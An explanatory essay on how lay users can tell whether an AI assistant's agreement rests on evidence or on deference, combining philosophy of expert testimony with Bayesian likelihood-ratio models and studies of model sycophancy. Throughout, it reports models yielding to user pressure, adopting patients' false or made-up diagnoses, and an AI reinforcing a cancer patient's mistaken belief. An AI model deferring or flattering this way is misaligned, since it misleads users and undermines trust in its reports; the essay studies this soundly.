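# How non-expert users can tell whether an AI's agreement reflects evidence or deference

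## The problem of judging an adviser who knows more than you

People now take medical, legal and technical questions to AI assistants, the chatbots and agents that run on language models. Many of these people are novices, who do not know the field well enough to settle the question themselves and have to rely on someone or something else. They often tell the assistant what they already think, and it often agrees. A novice cannot easily tell whether that agreement rests on evidence about the claim or only echoes the person who made it. Philosophers have long discussed an older form of this problem, which is how anyone can judge an expert without being one.

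A woman with no medical training has had a blocked nose and a dull pain behind her eyes for a week. She tells an AI assistant that she thinks her sinuses are causing the pain. The assistant replies that this fits her symptoms well, and explains how inflamed sinuses produce pressure.

The assistant could have reached that reply in different ways. Her symptoms may really point to the sinuses, and the assistant may have based its answer on them. In that case it would have named the sinuses even if she had suggested migraine. Or the assistant may have taken its answer from her. It would then have agreed with migraine just as readily, and its reply adds nothing to what she already believed. Or she and the assistant may share a mistake. Suppose that popular health pages attribute a kind of headache to the sinuses when it is usually migraine, and that she has read such pages and the language model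 was trained on similar text. The assistant would then have said "sinuses" even to a user who offered no opinion, so it is not echoing her, but it is wrong for the same reason she is. The reply could be worded identically in all three cases. The shared mistake is the hardest case for her, because checking whether the assistant was following her would not reveal it.

### Deference, error and invention

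Deference is agreement based on the user's apparent view rather than on evidence about the claim. On factual matters it is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with, validate or flatter a user beyond what the facts warrant. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted sycophantic behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are overt or work through tone, framing and omission. They also surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though respondents differed substantially over which behaviours count. The highest-rated item was the plainest form of deference, a change from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back.

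A deferential answer can be true. If the woman's sinuses are to blame, an assistant that echoes her is right, but she has learned nothing from its answer. Deference also doesn't require a motive. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in models' outputs because researchers can't observe intent in most experiments. Training on human approval is a known cause. Developers tune models on people's ratings of answers, which can reward agreement over accuracy. In the same survey, 88.7% of the researchers agreed that this kind of training is the primary cause.

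An assistant makes a plain error, as opposed to a deferential one, when it gets the question wrong whatever the user thinks. Researchers isolate deference by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) added lines such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Error rates rose both in the original models and in versions the researchers had trained to sound warmer. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* uses a stricter criterion, counting a wrong diagnosis as sycophantic only if it is the one the prompt suggested. The clearest case is a model that gives the right diagnosis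 to a neutral prompt but the wrong one when the prompt suggests it. The woman with the headache has seen only one reply, to a prompt that already included her opinion, so she has no neutral answer to compare it with.

An assistant can also invent a study, a drug or a figure, which researchers call hallucination. It can do this without being influenced by the user's opinion. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination separately from medical sycophancy, which it defines as a shift toward the user's false claim at the expense of the verified answer. The two can look alike to a user. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted that they had made-up diseases with names like "Avernex syndrome". One model, Gemma-3-27B, moved the made-up disease to the top of its list of diagnoses in half of these conversations.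 It had adopted the patient's false claim rather than inventing a disease itself.

Estimates of how often models defer depend heavily on how researchers test for it. Manoranjan and colleagues gave nine models 1,391 clinical cases rewritten as patients' own accounts. A simulated patient then suggested a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models ended up ranking the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations. When that diagnosis was a close rival of the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The researchers chose these two as the current free-tier models of the most widely used consumer assistants. Ping and colleagues found much lower rates. Across five open models and 500 medical questions, the rate of deference was 2.5% when the false claim came with the question and 7.0% when it came as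 a challenge to a correct answer the model had already given.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. Ping's team asked general medical questions with a verified answer and challenged the model once, whereas Manoranjan's team asked for a diagnosis from symptoms, where several answers can look reasonable, and kept pressing. Manoranjan's team also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to assistants that use it. In both studies the user is wrong, so the rates estimate how often a model agrees with a false belief. The woman wants to know whether she is right, given that the assistant agreed, and she cannot work that out from such a rate alone.

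Outside the laboratory, these failures can occur together. Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, had accounts with many AI tools and often used them to research his cancer, according to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026). His oncologist had recommended a combination of two drugs. As Manoranjan and colleagues retell the case, Riley refused the treatment because he came to believe, falsely, that he had a rare complication it would make worse. His son obtained contrary opinions from two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed. By the time Riley relented it was too late, and he died of the disease. His son Ben writes in the AI Incident Database that his father's use of AI "likely hastened his declining health". Manoranjan's team say both that the AI convinced Riley and that it reinforced what he believed. Misdescribing the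 study was an error of fact and reinforcing his belief was sycophancy, but neither Riley nor a reader of these accounts could easily tell how much each contributed.

### From Plato's doctor to Goldman's novice

In *Charmides*, Plato dramatizes the problem before he argues about it. Young Charmides has been waking with headaches, and his guardian Critias suggests that Socrates pretend to know a cure. Socrates plays along and says the cure is a leaf that works only if one recites a charm while using it. Charmides immediately offers to write the charm down.

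Later the conversation turns to whether a person could have a general knowledge of knowledge, which would let them tell who knows something and who does not, without knowing the particular subjects. Socrates argues that this would not help anyone catch a false doctor. Someone with only the general knowledge might recognise that a real doctor knows something. But to find out whether he knows medicine, they would have to question him about health and disease, and check that what he says is true and what he does is right, which requires knowing medicine themselves. So only another doctor can expose the pretender, and by this argument Charmides had no means of judging the man who offered him the leaf.

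The philosopher John Hardwig reached a similar point by considering modern science, where no one can check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he observes that a layperson typically has not carried out the inquiry behind an expert's view, may be unable to do so, cannot assess the results and may not even understand them. By asking the right questions, a layperson might spot "a few quacks, phonies, or incompetents", but only the more obvious ones. To confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent, he would generally have to know what doctors know. Asking other doctors only extends his dependence.

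Hardwig argues that such reliance can be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. People who thought everything through for themselves would only end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He holds that even a patient who faces conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, whether or not he has read up a little first. In a second paper, published in 1991, he called trust in experts "at least partially" blind, then dropped the qualification.

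Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to calling this trust "blind". If it were, he argues, a layperson who trusted an expert might gain knowledge but would seem to have no rational justification for relying on the expert. He replies that evidence about a speaker can matter greatly even to a listener who knows nothing about the subject. In one example, a driver rests in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. She may reasonably believe him. But if she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, she should stop believing him, even if she knows nothing about the cars.

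Goldman distinguishes two sets of reasons. The expert has reasons R for a conclusion, which the novice usually lacks. But the novice may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. R* concerns the expert rather than the subject matter. Goldman claims only that novices can have such reasons, a possibility he thinks Hardwig neglects. He does not claim that novices always have them or come by them easily.

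Goldman then names five sources from which a novice might draw R*. The first is the experts' own arguments, since a person who cannot follow the substance may still notice that one side answers objections and the other doesn't. The second is agreement from other experts with one side or the other. The third is appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and professional credentials. The fourth is evidence of interests or biases that bear on the question, such as a fee that depends on the answer. The fifth is the expert's track record on earlier questions whose answers have since become clear to everyone, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence.

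### An adviser who has already heard your opinion

Goldman drew up his list for a novice with two experts who contradict each other. Their disagreement gives the novice evidence, because each expert attacks the other's case and the novice can see how well the attacks hold up. It also gives the novice a reason to look for evidence. The woman with the headache usually has one adviser, and it agrees with her, so nobody raises an objection and she has little reason to look for one.

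Then there is the order in which things happen. Goldman's novice has no opinion on the matter, or none that he would trust, and so has nothing that the experts could copy. The woman put her opinion in her first message. This upsets Hardwig's account at a point he had no cause to worry about in 1985. Hardwig recommends what he calls rational deference, by the layperson to the expert, and he insists that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Where the assistant defers to the user and the user relies on the assistant, the chain leads back to the user, and no one along it has weighed the evidence. Hardwig does let a layperson reject an expert's word on certain grounds, among them that the expert is "knuckling under to social pressure" from others in the field. With an assistant, the pressure can come from the layperson. (Goldman has a formal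 result about opinions that merely follow other opinions, but there the person whom others follow is another putative expert and not the novice.)

An assistant that defers to its user may still be able to answer the question itself. This distinguishes it from Max, a man described in Grundmann's *Experts* who knows no advanced mathematics but gets the answer to any question by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always true, but Grundmann denies that he is an expert because he cannot do the mathematics himself. A deferring assistant also passes on someone else's answer, and its source is worse than Max's, since the answer is the user's own guess. But as Manoranjan and colleagues point out, a model may diagnose a case correctly and then drop the diagnosis after one objection, which shows that it had the ability. Goldman's novice has to decide which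 expert knows more "or who has better deployed his expertise to the question at hand". For the user of a capable assistant, the difficulty lies mostly in the second judgment, because a model's ability to pass medical examinations doesn't establish that it used that ability in a particular reply.

Finally, an assistant can argue any side. A human specialist usually holds one view of a case and would have to explain herself if she told the next patient the opposite. An assistant can write a competent case for sinuses to one user and for migraine to another with the same symptoms, and neither user sees the other's conversation. A fluent argument is therefore weak evidence that the assistant reached its conclusion through that argument. The trials by Manoranjan and colleagues suggest how loosely the conclusion can depend on the symptoms. In one condition, the simulated patient expressed mild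 doubt but named no disease and gave no medical information, and the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations on average. A neutral follow-up question produced the fewest changes in seven of the nine models, so for most of them the doubt itself, and not just the extra turn, seems to have changed the diagnosis.

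## When agreement counts as evidence

The woman with the headache suspected her sinuses before she typed anything, and the assistant agreed. How much more confident this should make her depends on how likely the assistant was to agree if her sinuses are the cause, compared with how likely it was if they are not. If it was equally likely to agree either way, its agreement alone should not change her confidence.

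### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) uses a blood test for prostate cancer as an example. The cancer usually raises the level of a protein called PSA, but an inflamed or enlarged prostate can raise it too. A high reading is still evidence of cancer because it is more common among men with the cancer than among men without it.

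Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of men with the cancer and 30% of men without it have a high reading. The ratio is then 3, so a high reading multiplies the odds of cancer by 3. A man who starts with a 10% chance of cancer has odds of 1 to 9. After a high reading his odds are 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. The reading is evidence of cancer, even though he still probably doesn't have it.

Only 10% of men with the cancer have a low reading, compared with 70% of men without it. A low reading therefore divides the odds of cancer by 7, while a high one only multiplies them by 3. Lahno argues that expert opinion can be lopsided in the same way, so that even a competent expert's "yes" may carry more or less weight than their "no".

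### What a second believer adds

*The problem of dependency* notes that many fields assume separate pieces of evidence support a claim more strongly when they are independent. To work out how much independence a novice needs, Goldman starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that a listener hears from several people who all accepted it uncritically. In both cases, the extra believers give a novice no extra reason to believe. But the followers are right exactly as often as the guru, so checking each follower's accuracy would not reveal that their agreement adds no evidence.

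Call the claim H, and let X and Y be two people who believe it. Write P(X | H) for the probability that X believes the claim if it is true. X's belief alone has the likelihood ratio

P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the two beliefs together have the ratio

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H).

The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of one, times the probability of the other given that the one has happened. So the combined ratio splits into two factors:

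[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand factor is what the novice already had from X, and the right-hand factor is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y believes the claim whenever X does, whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities on the right are then 1, so the factor is also 1.

Goldman next considers a Y who follows X only some of the time, say 80% or 40%. If the percentage is the same for true and false claims, the factor is still 1 (0.8/0.8 or 0.4/0.4). He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

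*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) describes a logic exam in which Chad rolls a die before each question. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answers with certainty, and if Beth is good at logic, he is right more often than not. But anyone who has seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, a user who has seen an assistant sometimes contradict people cannot conclude from this that its agreement is evidence.

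Goldman describes two ways Y could come to discriminate. Y may reach the belief without going through X, like a separate eyewitness. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and find that they fail. In the headache case, an assistant could work from the symptoms alone, or it could start from the woman's suggestion and check whether migraine fits better. Either way, it would have had a chance of catching her mistake.

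Frequent agreement is not a sign of copying, since people who are good at a subject tend to give the same answers. Barnett calculates that if two students, Beth and Chad, are each right five times in six, they must agree at least two-thirds of the time. Their beliefs are independent in the relevant sense if, among true claims and false claims considered separately, one student's believing a claim doesn't change the probability that the other believes it. Beth's answer alone justifies 83% confidence. If Chad's belief is independent of hers, his agreement raises that to 96%. If he always copies her, it stays at 83%.

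The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume this independence unless there is evidence against it. Goldman replied that experts in one field very often share influences, so the assumption is doubtful. The woman with the headache has a more specific reason to doubt the assistant's independence, because she told it what she thought.

### A model of an assistant that sometimes defers

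Now put the user in X's place and the assistant in Y's. Whatever her own hunch is worth is already part of her starting confidence, so only the right-hand factor matters. Let d, the deference rate, be the probability that the assistant simply echoes her. Otherwise it gives its own judgement, which is correct with probability a. It can agree with a true claim by echoing it or by judging it correctly, and with a false claim by echoing it or by misjudging it:

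P(agrees | claim true) = d + (1 − d)a

P(agrees | claim false) = d + (1 − d)(1 − a)

With a at 0.9 and a user who starts at 50%, the results are as follows.

| Deference rate d | Agrees if claim is true | Agrees if claim is false | Ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 | 83% | 10% |
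| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.73 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 82% | 1.2 | 54% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | never disagrees |

Even a little deference makes an assistant's agreement much weaker evidence. Agreement from an accurate assistant is valuable because the assistant seldom agrees with false claims, and echoing the user one time in ten (d = 0.1) nearly doubles how often it does. If the assistant's own judgement is better than chance, its agreement is still some evidence for any d below 1, but at d = 0.8 that evidence is very weak.

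Making the assistant more accurate makes its agreement only slightly more informative if it still defers to the user just as often. If it echoed the user half the time and was always right when it judged for itself, it would agree with every true claim and half the false ones, making it twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. In general, this ratio cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the fraction of the time the assistant echoes the user.

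Users who overlook deference can become overconfident without being biased themselves. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an agreeable chatbot tends to choose examples that fit the user's hypothesis. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence grows more confident with each one, though they contain no new information about the world. In the model above, a user who believes d is 0 when it is 0.8 moves from 50% to 90% confidence when the assistant agrees, but should move only to 54%.

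Disagreement, unlike agreement, is equally strong evidence at every deference rate below 1. The assistant disagrees only when it is judging for itself, so it disagrees with a true claim with probability (1 − d)(1 − a) and with a false one with probability (1 − d)a. The factor (1 − d) cancels, which leaves a ratio of a/(1 − a), or 9, against the claim. A user who starts out 80% sure of her claim should drop to about 31% if the assistant disagrees.

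An objection may still be mistaken. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives examples in which an assistant corrects a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, but also tells a user who rightly believes it is 6 that the answer is 5. With d at 0.5, the model assistant objects to 45% of false claims and 5% of true ones, so an objection is much more likely to be right than wrong. But a deferential assistant rarely objects. At d = 0.8, it lets 82% of false claims pass, so the lack of an objection is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

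### Where the model is too simple

The cancellation assumes that deference only ever adds agreement, and training against sycophancy might break that assumption. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 cases in which models had first answered wrongly and a simulated user then hesitantly offered the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Some of these refusals may be stubbornness. A model that sticks to its own wrong answer is judging badly, which lowers a but leaves the asymmetry in place. A model that has learned to contradict users by reflex would be a bigger problem for the assumption.

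Suppose an assistant echoes the user half the time, contradicts her by reflex one time in ten, and otherwise judges for itself with 90% accuracy. Its disagreement then has a ratio of about 3.3 instead of 9. If it echoes her eight times in ten and still contradicts her by reflex one time in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.7, because reflexive objections outnumber considered ones. So a contrarian reflex weakens disagreement most in the assistants whose agreement is already the weakest evidence. If an assistant had this reflex but never deferred, its agreement would keep the full ratio of 9 and only its disagreement would lose weight. Barnett describes an extreme version, in which two students are each right five times in six and disagree as often as that allows. They never give the same wrong answer, so when they agree they must be right.

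Commercial incentives could also push answers away from what the user thinks. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as on the tasks it advertises. A model with weak evidence should stay close to what the user already expected, so an answer far from that expectation makes the model look well informed. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best when its model's answers are further from the user's expectation than the evidence warrants. More frequent checking reduces this exaggeration but never removes it.

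The result changes if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. Checks tend to hurt a less reliable model, so its company then gains by moving at least some answers towards the user's view, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement of any company's product. It applies to estimates on a scale, where exaggeration makes an answer more extreme without reversing its direction, so an assistant that exaggerates would overstate its disagreements with the user but not invent them.

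The model also treats d as the same for every claim, but in practice it depends on what the user writes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), every model deferred more when a challenge named a specific wrong answer than when nearly identical wording named none. The woman with the headache named a specific answer, her sinuses. Confidence might matter as well. Barnett imagines Chad copying Beth when her notes show that she is at her most confident, and working the problem out himself when they don't. His agreement is then evidence only for the answers she is less sure of. If an assistant yielded to confident users and judged for itself with hesitant ones, a single overall rate would mislead both groups.

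Measured rates vary widely even for one model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice exam questions with an added line in which the user endorsed an answer other than the model's first one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. The Sonnet 5 rate is far above the 10.7% that Manoranjan and colleagues measured in their clinical conversations. One difference is that half of the suggestions in the exam questions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so some of the 78% was useful correction. A user could get closer to the right value of d for a headache than either figure by asking again with the opposite opinion attached.

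An average of this kind also hides the most important comparison, which is how often the assistant echoes true claims versus false ones. If an assistant with a = 0.9 echoes half of the true claims it hears and a fifth of the false ones, its agreement has a ratio of about 3.4 in favor of the claim, and its disagreement has a ratio of about 14 against it. If it instead echoes a fifth of the true claims and half of the false ones, the ratios fall to about 1.7 and 5.6.

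Finally, the model's assistant is equally accurate whether the user is right or wrong, which isn't true when the two share mistakes. Barnett mentions students whose teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, so they tend to fail on the same problems without copying from each other. If the woman and the assistant have both absorbed a popular error about sinus headaches, its accuracy might be 90% when she is right and 40% when she is wrong. Its agreement would then have a ratio of 1.5 even without deference, while its disagreement would still have a ratio of 4 against her.

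### Followers who choose well

An assistant that defers more readily to true claims than to false ones would meet Goldman's condition by deferring. The philosopher David Coady considered a similar possibility, in which the follower is skilled at choosing whom to follow. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he argues that Goldman's non-independence principle, which counts wholly dependent opinions only once, is "not in general true" and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

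*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate, uses weather forecasts to explain the objection to Goldman's argument. Sensible people who know a forecaster's record may repeat whatever he says about tomorrow's weather. Even if they are poor meteorologists themselves, they may be good at judging meteorologists. A novice who learns that such people follow him gains a reason to think he is reliable, and so to believe his forecast. On Coady's reading, Goldman's argument wrongly treats the probabilities as fixed. They measure what it is rational to believe on the evidence so far, so they can change as the novice learns more.

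Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, and right half the time. The novice gives a cold day a 50% chance until the forecaster predicts one, which raises her estimate to 70%. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather and never checks forecasts then repeats the prediction. If the neighbour repeats skilled forecasters 80% of the time and bluffers 20% of the time, the neighbour's agreement raises the novice's estimate to 82%.

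Goldman's formula gives the same answer if its probabilities include the novice's uncertainty about the forecaster. The neighbour repeats about 59% of the true forecasts and 30% of the false ones, because false forecasts come mostly from bluffers. The formula therefore still holds in Coady's example, but a novice cannot infer that a copier's agreement is worthless just because the copying is uncritical. Coady grants that there is some truth behind Goldman's principle, which he explains using the economics of information cascades, where people copy those who went before them.

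Jennifer Lackey pressed the objection further in 2013. By Barnett's account, she argues that a person can rely entirely on someone else's word and still assess the speaker's reliability, watch for reasons for doubt, and compare the claim with what they already believe. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, and holds that such a person's agreement adds support. She accepts that someone who merely parrots a claim adds none, but says this is because parroting is irrational, so someone who parrots was never the other believer's equal. She concludes that no principle about dependence is needed to explain this.

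Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because the millions were bound to agree with one another and their opinions count as one. On Barnett's account, a further opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion already counted.

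This account also preserves much of what Lackey noticed. If Chad copies Beth's answers but catches half of her mistakes, an observer cannot be sure that he will agree with her. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises the observer's confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. Suppose instead that Chad checks only whether Beth is generally reliable. His copying then gives an observer new evidence only if the observer doesn't already know that he judged her reliable.

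To be a follower of Coady's sort, an assistant would have to follow users who are likely to be right and resist the others. Shapira and colleagues found some of this selectivity in the models they tested. The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever was presented as more trustworthy. But the models largely accepted these signs of reliability without verification. A user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is hard to justify as a judgement of reliability.

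A model that rarely defers to users isn't necessarily good at judging whom to follow. Opus 5 followed users far less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Each model followed a credible source only about 1.3 times as often as it followed the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods that make a model yield less to unsupported pressure often make it respond less to evidence too.

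Coady's example also differs from the woman's situation in that his novice learns from the neighbours that a third person, the forecaster, is reliable. An assistant that defers to its user treats the user herself as reliable. If she writes that she is a nurse and the assistant defers to her for that reason, its agreement reflects a credential she already knew she had. By Barnett's test, she could have predicted that agreement. The deference could teach her something only if the assistant recognised signs of competence in her message that she could not recognise in herself.

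## Telling deference apart from learning, courtesy and following instructions

An assistant can have good reasons to change its answer, such as a new fact from the user or a request to write something different. It defers on a claim when, given the same evidence, it would have expressed more or less support for the claim if the user had seemed to hold another view.

An assistant can defer to a user by changing how strongly it supports a claim. Suppose it tells the woman with the headache that her sinuses are "very likely" the cause, but would have called them "possible" if she had suspected migraine. It is deferring to her, even though it would not have contradicted her in either case. This can happen even if the user doesn't state a view. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users with political personas who never named their ideology. The chatbots still expressed different levels of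 confidence in the same facts depending on the persona, and they moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations.

The definition compares the actual conversation with a hypothetical one, so the result depends on what the user says in the hypothetical one. An assistant might name the sinuses as the cause both when the woman suggests them and when she offers no opinion, but name migraine if she suggests migraine. Comparing her sinus suggestion with the neutral question shows no effect. Comparing it with the migraine suggestion is more useful to her, because it shows that the assistant can follow her suggestion over her symptoms.

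That comparison also gives the deference rate d in the simple model of an assistant that sometimes echoes its user. Suppose the woman's sinuses are the cause, and migraine is the only alternative. If she suggests sinuses, the assistant names them with probability d + (1 − d)a. If she suggests migraine, it names sinuses only when it answers independently and correctly, which has probability (1 − d)a. The difference between these probabilities is d, however accurate the assistant is.

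A low deference rate does not guarantee that an assistant's agreement is informative. An assistant that blamed the sinuses for every headache would defer to nobody, but its agreement would not be evidence that the sinuses were the cause. For agreement to be informative, the assistant's answer must change when the evidence changes and stay the same when only the user's view does.

### New facts and new pressure

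If the woman adds that light makes the pain worse and that she feels sick, the assistant should take migraine more seriously. This is learning, because the evidence has changed. If she only repeats that she is sure it's her sinuses, she has given it no new evidence.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models resist pressure and accept evidence in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. To illustrate its rules, it describes a team lead who believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent when the team lead says "I need you to take my side", but should change its view when the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Across eight models, the most common failure was yielding to pressure, which occurred in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. No model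 failed by refusing to revise its view when given good evidence.

Pressure can also look like an argument. In one prompt used by Shapira and colleagues, the user claims to have reasoned that an answer follows from "the key fact in the question", but doesn't give the reasoning. An assistant that changes its answer in response has learned only that the user is confident. Shapira's team judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. An unsupported assertion can happen to be true, and good evidence can sometimes point to a wrong answer.

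Users' beliefs also affect what they report. A woman who suspects a sinus problem will mention her blocked nose but may not think to mention that light bothers her. An assistant that judges only by her message may agree with her without deferring. Its agreement is still weak evidence that she is right, because her belief affected which symptoms she reported.

### When the user's opinion is itself evidence

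Suppose a doctor describes a patient's headache to the assistant and adds that she thinks the sinuses are the cause. Her opinion is evidence, and it would be odd for the assistant to ignore it. But this means that changing her opinion also changes the evidence, so the definition seems to fail. The simplest solution is to hold everything constant except the user's bare opinion, whoever the user is. Under this definition, the assistant does defer to the doctor, and some of that deference is reasonable. It becomes sycophancy when the assistant gives her opinion more weight than it deserves.

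Even reasonable deference gives the doctor no new evidence. Suppose her opinion alone justifies odds of 4 to 1 that the sinuses are the cause, or 80%. The assistant's own reading of the notes, which is independent of hers, favours neither answer. A rational assistant that hears her opinion will also arrive at 4 to 1 and tell her the sinuses are probably the cause. If she treats this as a second opinion and multiplies the two sets of odds, she gets 16 to 1, or 94%. She should have stayed at 80%, because multiplying the odds counts her own opinion twice.

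Agreement can even be a reason for her to become less confident. If the assistant's reading of the notes counts 2 to 1 against the sinuses, it halves her odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 and still tells her that the sinuses are the likelier cause. But its reading is the only new information, and it should lower her confidence from 80% to 67%. If its reading had counted 2 to 1 in favour, it would have ended at 8 to 1 and given her the same answer, "probably the sinuses", but her confidence should have risen to 89%.

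If the assistant had weighed the doctor's opinion correctly and reported its final odds, she could adopt them in place of her own. But she usually can't know how much weight it gave her opinion. A colleague who hadn't heard her view could use the assistant's conclusion more easily, because all of it would be new to the colleague, including the part that came from the doctor.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the weight an opinion deserves from the extra weight a model gives it because it is the user's. They asked language models how likely various outcomes were, including how a conversation would end and whether an action would be judged moral. Each question came in three versions. One contained no opinion, one said that a named third person believed in the outcome, and one had the user say "I believe". If a model's estimate shifts more when the user states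 the belief than when the third person holds it, the researchers attribute the extra shift to sycophancy.

They measured the movement in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A shift of 0.4 would take a probability of 50% to about 60%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by about that much when the user stated a belief, and four-fifths as much when the belief was a third person's. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, shifted by 0.55 for the user's belief and slightly the other way for a third person's, so its whole shift came from the belief being the user's.

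A third person is an imperfect comparison, though. The woman can feel her own headache, so her opinion about it may deserve more weight than a stranger's. The comparison can also hide some deference to the user, as Atwell and colleagues recognise, because a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

The Bayesian part of BASIL checks a model against its own probabilities. The model estimates how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. BASIL uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence, then measures how far off the model's actual answer is. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, adding the user's opinion generally made the error worse. When it had underreacted, the opinion usually moved its answer closer to the calculated probability, but for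 the wrong reason. This test measures only consistency, so a model with absurd but consistent probabilities would pass. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model can be marked wrong even for giving a doctor's opinion the weight it deserves.

A model can become less biased towards users without becoming much more useful to them. As one remedy, Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra weight it gave to a user's "I believe" over a third person's belief fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the third person's belief, which had barely affected the model before, now had an effect of 0.66, so the total effect of the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. Although the model now treated its user much like anyone else, its answers would still have shifted considerably towards a user's own hunch.

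### Courtesy

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes work by researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, who distinguish numerical sycophancy, where a model moves its answer towards the user's beliefs, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Only numerical sycophancy is deference on a claim. An assistant that says "that's a sensible thing to suspect, but your symptoms fit migraine better" supports migraine as the explanation just as much as one that says so bluntly.

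Tone can still affect how much support a reply expresses. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of an assistant that opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious objection among minor edits. A reader would think the assistant approved of the draft. Politeness counts as deference when the user's view prompts it and it changes how a reasonable reader would understand the verdict.

Pulipaka and colleagues score courtesy separately from yielding, and their results suggest that a model can yield less without becoming less courteous. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4% of the conversations designed to test for it. Instructions to put accuracy first cut this to 7.4%, but the model then ignored or mishandled what the user had shared in 41.8% of conversations designed to test empathy, up from 5.5%. A third set of instructions, which asked for both firmness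 and warmth, reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder than it was with ordinary instructions. The researchers had tuned this third set to their own scoring rules, so other tests might show a smaller benefit. Even so, the warmth or coldness of a reply doesn't prove whether the model is deferring to the user or judging independently.

### Instructions, and the premises inside them

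A user preparing for a debate may ask for talking points in favour of school uniforms. The assistant would write much the same points for someone who privately opposed uniforms but had been assigned to defend them, because the points depend on the instruction and very little on the user's own view. Neither user has good reason to treat them as the assistant's opinion.

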